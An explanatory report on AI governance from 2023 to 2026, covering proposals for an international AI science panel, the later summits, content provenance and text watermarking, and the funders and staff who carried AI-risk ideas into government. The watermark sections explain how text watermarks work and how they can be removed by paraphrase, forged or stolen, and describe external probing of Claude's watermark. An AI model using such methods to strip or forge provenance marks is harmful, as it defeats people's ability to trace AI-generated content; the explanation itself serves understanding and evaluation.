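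On 19 October 2023 the idea came back in the Financial Times. Suleyman (2023), in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety and addressed the proposal to the coming summit. Mustafa Suleyman ran Inflection AI, one of the companies that had made commitments to the White House in July. He and Schmidt wanted computer scientists to run the panel, with no diplomats in charge, and wanted it to avoid both original research and policy advice so that it could stay impartial. They also hoped companies would get used to reporting to it before any law made them. (They complained that "actionable suggestions are in short supply", some months after Abi Olvera had finished collecting 443 of them.)

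A week later, Sunak announced that he would propose a global expert panel to publish a report on the state of AI science. He said that governments should "take inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change", the same words Suleyman and Schmidt had used. The next day, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) listed design principles. Its co-authors included Jason Matheny of RAND and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The shared phrase suggests contact or a common brief, but it is an ordinary one. A week is also little time to turn an article into an offer to 28 countries, so Suleyman and Schmidt may equally have been supporting a plan they knew was coming.

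The governments at Bletchley backed a single report, which the British technology department had commissioned from Bengio, rather than a permanent body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A group of academics would write the report, with advice from experts nominated by the participating countries. Governments would not approve it line by line. The writers could therefore work quickly and without diplomats editing the text, but governments had not accepted the findings as their own.

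Critics doubted that the IPCC model would suit AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, opposed the idea in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, but it also criticised the IPCC itself, calling its reports "supposedly authoritative". Trager (2024) raised a more practical difficulty in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, although he favoured a similar "Commission on Frontier AI". Climate scientists could draw on decades of published work, while research on advanced AI was still limited. Companies also held much of the best evidence.

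Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The report mostly used the term "general-purpose AI" and covered a wider range of harms than the summit had, including bias, effects on jobs and loss of privacy, as well as weapons and loss of control. This partly met the critics' objection. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and some 30 countries and international organisations backed it. The United States, which had supported the first edition, did not back the second.

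The United Nations has meanwhile created a body closer to the 2018 proposal. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must produce a summary report every year. Its mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel is permanent, unlike Bengio's report, but neither the panel nor Bengio can make companies share unpublished evidence.

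### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

The next meetings moved steadily away from frontier risk. The Seoul summit, in May 2024, stayed closest to Bletchley's focus. It produced the companies' safety commitments, and 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as models that could help make chemical weapons or evade human oversight, aiming to have proposals ready for the following summit, in France. Seoul also made innovation and inclusion official themes alongside safety.

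The main statement from the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, concerned inclusive and sustainable AI and contained no risk thresholds. It was the third declaration in the summit series. Fifty-eight countries signed it, including China, according to EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain, which had started the series to discuss severe risks, refused partly because the statement neglected them. Its government complained that the statement did not adequately address national security and global governance.

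India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration dealt mainly with access to AI and its benefits for development, and treated safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes. None of the bolder ideas that participants had put off at Bletchley became an obligation at any of the three meetings.

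The vocabulary of 2023 has lasted better in law and national security. Recent American laws on frontier AI center on "catastrophic risk", and the European Union's code of practice lists loss of control among four systemic risks, according to the Center for Data Innovation. In October 2025, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in his annual speech on threats of autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, according to the House of Lords Library. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

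## Watermarks and records of where content came from

The promise to mark AI-generated content in the texts of 2023 had different origins from the tests and thresholds. News organisations and software companies had been working on ways to mark content since 2019, out of concern about faked videos of politicians. People who worried about catastrophe took little part in this work, and none of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas of April 2023 concerned marking.

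The two main techniques are provenance records and watermarks. A provenance record is a signed note, usually attached to a file, of who or what made the content and how it has changed. A watermark is a signal in the content itself that a detector can find later, such as a pattern in a picture's pixels or a text's words. A provenance record can hold a detailed history and is very hard to fake, but anyone can delete it. A watermark is harder to lose, but it usually carries much less information and the detector can be wrong.

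### How a signed record works

The main provenance standard comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its name for the record is a manifest, or "Content Credential". The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a camera that supports the standard. When someone takes a photograph, the camera makes a manifest in four steps:

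1. It writes a series of statements, called assertions, such as details of the camera and the fact that it created the image.
2. It computes a hash of the image, which is a short string that a mathematical function derives from the data. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash. The hash becomes another assertion and ties the manifest to that image.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private cryptographic key.
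4. It embeds the assertions, the claim and the signature in the image file.

To check the photograph, a program computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then uses the matching public key to test the signature, and checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check websites (C2PA, 2025). An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest that lists the earlier image as an "ingredient", so each edit extends the image's recorded history. If an AI system made the picture, the manifest can record that and include the prompt.

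A successful check shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the image since. It cannot show that the image isn't misleading, since a photographer can sign a picture of a staged scene. A missing record is not good evidence of a fake either, because using the standard is optional. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

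The record is also easy to lose. When someone uploads a photograph, a social media platform typically makes copies at other sizes or qualities. The copies look the same, but their data differ, so the original hash no longer matches. A platform that supports the standard can sign a new manifest describing the change. Others routinely remove or corrupt the record, as C2PA acknowledged in September 2025. It recommends keeping a copy of the manifest in an online repository, where software can find it using either an invisible watermark in the image or a "fingerprint", a summary of the picture's features that changes little when someone resizes it. Fingerprints can match the wrong picture, so C2PA advises that a person review the result.

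### From Davos to an open standard

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, traced his company's involvement to the World Economic Forum at Davos in early 2019. He had shown several deepfakes (convincing AI-made videos of people saying things they never said) to the director of a major news organisation, who asked what anyone could do about them. According to his account (Microsoft, 2021), he went home and assembled researchers to design a system that could authenticate a video from the camera's sensor to the viewer's screen. In 2020 Microsoft, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times set up Project Origin to try the idea on news. A publisher would sign a fingerprint of each video, and the viewer's browser would check it against a ledger.

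Adobe, which makes Photoshop, had started a parallel effort in November 2019 with The New York Times Company and Twitter. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) put more weight on attribution, letting creators identify themselves and show how much they had altered an image. The two projects combined their efforts in February 2021, when Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA. The founding announcement, C2PA (2021), gave the group's purpose as dealing with "disinformation, misinformation and online content fraud".

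The coalition released version 1.0 of its standard on 26 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released. C2PA (2022) presented it as suitable for "regulatory bodies and government agencies" as well as for software and online platforms. Engineers could already build products to this standard, while most of the proposals that governments considered in 2023 existed only as a paper or a list.

### Hiding a signal in the choice of words

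Plain text has nowhere to embed a manifest, and people copy and paste text without the file it came from. A watermark for text therefore has to be in the words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, January 2023) described a simple way to do this.

A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer and colleagues added three steps before the draw. The software hashes the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. If the hash depends on a secret key, only someone with the key can rebuild the lists.

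Adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by e², or about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model will choose the green one 88 percent of the time. But if the model has just written "Barack" and gives "Obama" a 99 percent probability of coming next, it will still choose "Obama" 93 percent of the time, even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. The watermark mostly affects choices where several words are plausible.

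To test a text, a detector rebuilds the list for each token and counts the green ones. It does not need the model. If the text has *T* tokens, *G* of them green, and the green list is a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the detector calculates:

z = (*G* − γ*T*) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

This measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce, in standard deviations. In one of the paper's examples, a quarter of the vocabulary was green and the text had 36 tokens. Someone writing without the watermark would use about 9 green tokens, but the text had 28:

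z = (28 − 9) ÷ √(0.25 × 0.75 × 36) ≈ 7.3

The probability of such an excess by chance is less than one in a trillion. The paper suggested treating anything above 4 as watermarked, which would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human texts. At that rate, a school system that tested a million honest essays would wrongly accuse about 30 pupils. In a trial with 200-token passages, the detector found 98.4 percent of the watermarked ones. Those it missed were mostly predictable, such as text the model had memorised.

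### Aaronson's scheme and SynthID

Adding to the scores slightly changes how often the model uses each word. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had proposed a method in 2022 that leaves the probabilities alone and replaces only the random draw. A secret key and the last few words determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. If *p* is the word's probability, the model picks the word with the highest value of:

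*r*^(1/*p*)

Suppose a word with a probability of 0.9 gets an *r* of 0.8. Its value is 0.78, and a rival with a probability of 0.1 needs an *r* above about 0.975 to beat it. Over many contexts, each word is chosen at a rate equal to its probability. A detector with the key can still identify the watermark, because the chosen words have unusually high values of *r*.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each word by a tournament instead. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes the procedure. The model draws a set of candidate words from its usual probabilities and pairs them off, and the winners advance through further rounds until one is left. In each round, the key and the preceding words determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are broken at random. When two different words meet, the winner has a 1 unless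 both have a 0, so it has a 1 three-quarters of the time instead of half. The detector averages these digits over the whole text. When only one word makes sense, both candidates are the same word, so the average stays at one half and there is no signal.

Google tested text watermarking on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The United Nations University reports that Google also uses the SynthID name for marks in photos, audio and video.

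### What governments adopted in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House they would develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated sound and images. The promise did not cover text. DW's *AI* reported that it did, but the official quoted in the article mentioned only audio and visual content.

Text may have been left out because a finished standard existed for images and nothing comparable existed for text. It may also have been left out because companies would not agree to include it. In August 2024 The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year, since roughly the time of the commitments. The company was divided over releasing the watermark, and some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it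 had one.

No published record shows who proposed the marking promise. Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, was among the first seven signatories, and Adobe signed in September. The coalition also used the word "provenance" for its own work. A company that had spent four years on a standard would probably mention it when officials asked what it could offer. C2PA is therefore the likely source of the provenance half of the promise, though the wording "watermarking, or both" also let companies that didn't use the standard sign. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

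The White House's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), followed in October. Section 4.5, which dealt with marking, instructed officials and imposed no duty on companies. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on existing ways to authenticate, label and detect content, and on ways to stop AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It then had 180 days to write guidance. The president's budget office then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the government's own content. If every step had taken its full time, the last would have been due in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

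The order's definition of watermarking included text, which the July promise had left out. It also described the embedded information as "typically difficult to remove", which was optimistic for text.

The Hiroshima code adopted the July promise with little change. China had already gone further. Its rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-made and AI-altered media, date from January 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so alarm over it can hardly have produced them.

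| Measure | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| China's deep-synthesis rules, January 2023 | AI-made and AI-altered media | Binding regulation |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | AI-generated sound and images | Promise by companies |
| US order, section 4.5, October 2023 | Studies of all synthetic content, then labels for official content | Binding on agencies only |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | AI-generated content | Voluntary |
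| EU AI Act, from August 2026 | AI-generated text, images, sound and video | Legal duty for providers |

The Western governments were using the provenance standard for a somewhat different purpose from the one its inventors intended. The BBC wanted to prove that its own videos were real, and a publisher with that aim will keep its records intact. In 2023 officials mainly wanted to help people recognise fakes, but someone spreading a fake has good reason to delete the record. C2PA can help people recognise fakes only if so much genuine content carries records that a missing record looks suspicious. By September 2025 the coalition had more than 300 members, which shows wide support for the standard but not how many pictures reach viewers with their records intact.

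### Removing and forging a watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated how much of a text an attacker would have to change to defeat their watermark. Their example is a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, with half the vocabulary on the green list. An attacker who knows the lists replaces 200 of the tokens. Each replacement can turn at most two tokens red: the new token and the next one, whose list depends on it. That leaves at least 600 green tokens when chance would give 500, so the z-score is still about 6.3. They estimated that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing about a quarter of the tokens.

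The calculation assumes that the attacker swaps single words, which is laborious. Another AI system can paraphrase the whole text in seconds and change nearly every word. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, but replies that such a text is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person does the rewriting, but not if another AI system does, because the text is still AI-generated and carries at most the second system's watermark.

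A text watermark depends on the model having a choice of words, so some texts cannot carry one, however good the algorithm. A model completing "2 + 2 =" has only one sensible answer, the same one a person would give, so a detector has nothing to measure. Computer code has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Watermarks can also be forged. Someone who knows which words are green can write a text by hand that the detector attributes to the model, perhaps to discredit the company or an author. Kirchenbauer and colleagues said developers could either publish the detector or keep it private behind an online service. Publishing it lets anyone check a text, but also makes the watermark easier to forge or remove. Keeping the key secret reduces that danger, although researchers have studied "watermark stealing", in which an attacker works out the pattern from a model's answers. The public also has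 to trust the company's verdict if the key is secret.

Downloadable models are even harder to watermark, because the methods above change how the software picks words, and anyone running a model on their own computer can leave that step out. Researchers have tried to train the watermark into the model's weights instead. Even if that works, a person who wants unmarked text can pick a different model. Watermarks are therefore most useful for detecting text whose source no one has tried to hide, which probably includes most spam and many school essays. They offer much less protection against state propaganda.

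### The European duty and Claude's watermark

The EU AI Act's duty to put machine-readable marks in content, which falls on the companies that provide AI systems, took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. California's transparency rules took effect at about the same time, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*, and China had issued further labelling rules in 2025. The law firm explains that a separate, much narrower EU duty to tell readers about AI-generated text generally applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

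About 190 organisations signed a code of practice on how to comply. Anthropic signed in July 2026, and on 14 August it announced that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, citing the EU law as the reason. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no reliable way to limit it to Europe. Claude also attaches a C2PA record to images and some other files. The text watermark contains no information about the user, and Anthropic cautions that detecting it shows only that Claude was probably involved, since Claude may have translated or heavily edited something a person wrote.

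In 2023, Anthropic promised the White House that it would mark sound and images, which Claude hardly produced. It began marking text, Claude's main product, only when European law required it, three years after Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a workable method. The law explains this timing better than the earlier research does. Google is a partial exception because it had added SynthID-Text to Gemini by 2024, before the law's requirement applied.

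By early December 2026 the watermark covered 19 Claude models, including many released before August, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. In six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Only selected organisations can use the detector, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some businesses, so an ordinary reader can't use it to check a suspicious article.

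Desyatirikov checked whether someone without the key could at least confirm that Claude has a watermark. He used a published test that asks a model to copy the start of a sentence and finish it with one of four words, such as the names of fruits. In a watermarked model, the last few tokens before the choice should bias it in the same direction however the sentence began. Ten versions of the test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic states that the model is watermarked. An experiment on an open model suggested a possible reason. SynthID-Text does not mark a word if the same sequence of tokens that comes just before it has already occurred. If the software also counts sequences in the user's prompt, copying from the prompt turns the watermark off for the word the model chooses.

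He then made Claude assemble a long number itself before choosing a fruit. How often Fable chose its favourite fruit now varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number's last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models then without a watermark. By November Anthropic had added the watermark to both. Sonnet 5 then went from 12 points to 47, with much the same pattern as Fable, but Haiku 4.5 barely changed. An open model with no watermark also varied by 59 points in a version of the test, and Fable had refused 44 percent of the requests. Desyatirikov considered a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, but reported the planned test as inconclusive. He has asked Anthropic for access to the detector.

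## The people, institutions and money that carried the ideas into government

Microsoft and Adobe could bring the provenance standard to the White House themselves, since both had helped to found C2PA and had signed the voluntary commitments. The compute threshold and the licensing proposals were not tied to a product, and reached officials through research centres, fellowships and people changing jobs. One donor paid for much of that work.

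The donor was Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists prioritise preventing an AI catastrophe. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff estimate that Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI by 2023. They found that funders mainly supported technical research until ChatGPT made politicians interested, and then quickly increased their spending on policy.

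### Research centres

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that had yet to launch. It gave another $42 million in 2021. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), this $97 million was almost all of CSET's funding. CSET replied that it chose its own research projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers focused on harms AI was already causing.

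Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House in March 2021 and moved to RAND in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could spend both grants at his discretion.

The British route into government was much cheaper. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford University, spent $3.9 million in 2023, and Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) describes memos for British policymakers, staff seconded to the technology department and remarks at the Bletchley summit. Former fellows went to the UK AI Safety Institute, RAND, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Lennart Heim arrived on a GovAI fellowship with little experience, co-wrote the know-your-customer proposal for cloud companies, and left to lead a team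 at RAND. Two other staff members went to Anthropic, one as chief of staff to its president. An annual report is partly an appeal to donors, so its claims of influence need some discounting, but the job moves are easy to check.

GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, called 2023 a moment "for which we have been preparing for years", but wrote in the same note that "concrete policy proposals are in short supply". The two statements are consistent if GovAI had mostly prepared people. A department that suddenly needed someone who understood compute could borrow one, and that person could then write the proposal.

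Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and a proposal, published by GovAI, for sharing information about foundation models in Britain.

### Staff on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow an employee from a university or think tank while that employer keeps paying the salary. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such case from government records. While Matheny was at the White House, he used the act to hire Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Buchanan later became President Biden's special adviser on AI.

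Some critics called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz funded CSET and had invested in Anthropic in 2021. But according to the records, the government repaid Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. The Washington Examiner also noted that Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China and that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep them. A company's later support for a policy is very weak evidence that its investor arranged it. Buchanan said that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

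Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 to pay for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By October 2023, more than a dozen Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND and CSET. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing bill with Senator Hawley, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the bill.

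Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, described this influence as covert, which is only partly fair, since Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a better complaint when he told Politico that routing the money through Horizon hid its original source. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders had policy interests.

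Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not direct fellows to particular offices and did not screen them for belief in long-term AI risk. On screening, however, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophes, though it expected no particular worldview. Some placements also mattered less than the list suggests. The fellow in Senator Todd Young's office mostly worked on biotechnology, according to his spokesperson, and an aide said the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act.

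Horizon was copying an established practice. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also paid for technology fellows in Congress. Winters criticised Schmidt Futures, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, for indirectly paying White House science staff in *Playing Both Sides* (2022). Congress and the agencies kept accepting staff funded by outside groups because they employed too few technical experts. Zwetsloot said he hoped governments would one day hire enough permanent experts to make his fellowship unnecessary.

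### The companies' own people

AI companies had less need for intermediaries. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85 percent of them. A former top aide to Schumer had become a policy executive at Microsoft, the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum.

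Companies also influenced policy by acting first. In 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, AI policy experts named agenda-setting as an important way for industry to influence policy. Fewer named direct advocacy. The experts were concerned that voluntary measures, such as Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments, would become the starting point for regulation. The later laws on safety frameworks in California and New York suggest that they did.

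### What RAND did for the executive order

On 19 April 2023, the day Matheny proposed reporting thresholds to a Senate subcommittee, his colleague Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said the document was not yet final.

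This may be the unsigned licensing memo whose figures match Matheny's testimony, though that is a guess based on the date and subject. Either way, a detailed proposal was circulating in Congress within two days of Muehlhauser's warning that he knew of none ready to implement. Some of the preparation was private, as seemed possible from the thin public record.

In mid-December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had also helped to write the executive order. It cited a recorded meeting, days before the signing, at which Matheny spoke about RAND's assistance to the White House. It also said that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contains the reporting duty. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller contribution, saying that RAND had given initial recommendations for some provisions.

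Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre on biological threats and new technologies, told VentureBeat that the article had a "conspiratorial tone". He said RAND had been giving policymakers research for decades and "it is literally what we do". He also said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order, and pointed out that companies had promised in July to protect model weights, months before his team's report on the subject.

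The dispute reached Congress that month, when the House science committee wrote to NIST with concerns about outside research groups (DailyAI, *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body*, 2023). Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He accused the administration of using AI safety as a pretext to control speech, and RAND of helping it protect large AI companies from competition.

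Parts of the letter are wrong or out of date. Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's September 2023 testimony, but the order addresses only five, mostly in weaker form. He described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Matheny had left at the end of 2023, according to a later VentureBeat article. He also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

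The claims about RAND and CSET rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Alstott privately circulated a licensing proposal in April 2023 | His email, which RAND confirmed. The figure of 40 staff is his own |
| RAND helped with the executive order | Matheny's remarks and RAND's own statement |
| RAND wrote substantial drafts of Section 4 | Politico's unnamed sources. No draft is public |
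| The order adopted all of Alstott's proposals | Cruz's comparison of two public texts, which contradict it |
| Buchanan worked at the White House while on Georgetown's payroll | Government records |
| Open Philanthropy's grants determined what RAND recommended | Inference from the funding and personal ties. RAND denies it |

The overlap between Matheny's testimony and Section 4 of the order makes a substantial RAND contribution believable. But RAND's influence had limits. Whoever wrote the first draft, someone in government decided to leave out the licences and outside assessors that Matheny and Alstott wanted.

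Better evidence probably exists. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* lists five sets of information that Cruz requested from RAND, including its meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023 and the documents and research it had given the government. The drafts, if they survive, would settle most of the argument.

### Did the companies gain?

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971, established companies welcome strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to follow them.

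Deborah Raji, the auditing researcher, argued in Politico's October article that licensing would entrench the few companies able to meet its requirements. She and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also thought that talk of catastrophe was distracting from bias, misinformation and privacy. Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would legislate on AI only once before moving on. If he was right, a focus on distant risks could leave those problems unaddressed.

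The financial ties gave critics reason for suspicion. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants. Matheny joined Anthropic's trust in September 2023, shortly before the order. RAND said it had checked the appointment for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial interest in the company.

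Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would put costs on the richest companies and leave start-ups alone. He was mostly right about the 2023 order, since any company that reached its general threshold could easily afford a report. The order therefore imposed little cost on large companies and only a small barrier to others. Raji's objection applies much better to licensing, which did not pass, and not all the companies wanted it. Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, even though Moskovitz had invested in the company.

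The critics who complained about attention had a stronger case about where the order used its legal force than about how much space it gave each subject. Most of the order concerned subjects such as privacy, discrimination, workers and competition, as a summary of the Executive Office of the President's text shows, and many pages instructed officials to work on present harms. However, the main new duties on AI developers came from Section 4.2, which concerned weapons, hacking and loss of control.

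It is also hard to tell whether money changed anyone's mind. Donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged. Nevo made a similar point about personal ties. Effective altruists had until recently been among the main groups working on AI safety, he said, so there was a decent chance that someone with long experience in the field had dealt with them. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that many officials had worked on AI risk long before effective altruists arrived in Washington. Even so, a grant that changes nobody's opinion can pay more people to promote a view full time, and officials may then think that view is more common than it is.

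Academic research supports parts of both cases. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about industry's influence. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One economist thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. The sample was small, and Wei was a RAND fellow, which is awkward for a study of influence on AI policy.

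In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues took a more critical view of industry. They identified 27 ways companies try to capture regulation and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires less of it. Companies that make these arguments are asking for fewer rules, while Cruz accused them of the opposite. The count measures what journalists reported around major AI events, and Birhane and colleagues caution that it does not show how much capture takes place.

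Evidence about Britain is thinner. The one British expert in Wei and colleagues' study said companies held workshops that framed which harms policymakers should worry about. The expert also thought that treating AI as a technical discipline shut out civil society groups with a stake in it. Baroness Harding made a similar complaint about the taskforce's advisory board, although Hogarth and his staff, unlike the companies, had no product to protect.

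A 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises, described a close network that relies heavily on trust and reputation, has outsized influence on policy and risks becoming a monoculture. The network's access to officials could therefore distort policy without anyone acting in bad faith. An official who consults GovAI, RAND and Anthropic may think that three independent sources agree, when the people who work there have trained together and read one another's drafts.

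### After power changed hands

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) listed five conditions that help experts persuade governments. The issue should be prominent and uncertain, and the policy field should be coherent. The experts should have access to decision-makers, get involved early, while the questions still look technical, and be credible and more united than their rivals. The people around RAND, CSET and GovAI met most of these conditions in 2023, but their access to the White House depended heavily on who was president.

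Matheny, Alstott and Buchanan had all worked in the Biden White House, and Moskovitz had once pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump. By the autumn of 2024, opponents of the order could therefore present it as the work of a Democratic donor's friends, and Cruz largely did so in his letter. He became chairman of the committee when Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025.

These connections probably did not cause Trump to revoke the order, since a new president can cancel a predecessor's order for any reason. RAND researchers had warned of this in April 2024 and urged Congress to consider more permanent measures, according to a passage that Cruz quoted against them. But the connections made the order easier to attack and left its supporters with few allies in the new administration. Most of Biden's senior AI officials moved to universities and think tanks, and some to industry,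 according to Pirate Wires.

The companies adapted more easily to the change of president, and OpenAI kept its access while the think tanks lost much of theirs. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and stood beside him to announce Stargate, a huge data-centre project. In December 2025, shortly after OpenAI had argued for federal law to override state AI rules, Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws he considered burdensome. The timing does not prove that OpenAI persuaded him.

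Testing also gained new supporters. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, praised it for letting national security agencies run voluntary tests of the most powerful models. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, so support for testing no longer depended on the people who had promoted it under Biden. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been talking to AI developers for months, had a prominent role, while several agencies with more technical expertise would only advise.

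Moskovitz has since tried to reduce the appearance of a conflict. In 2025 he transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. The personal ties remain, because its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by then, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

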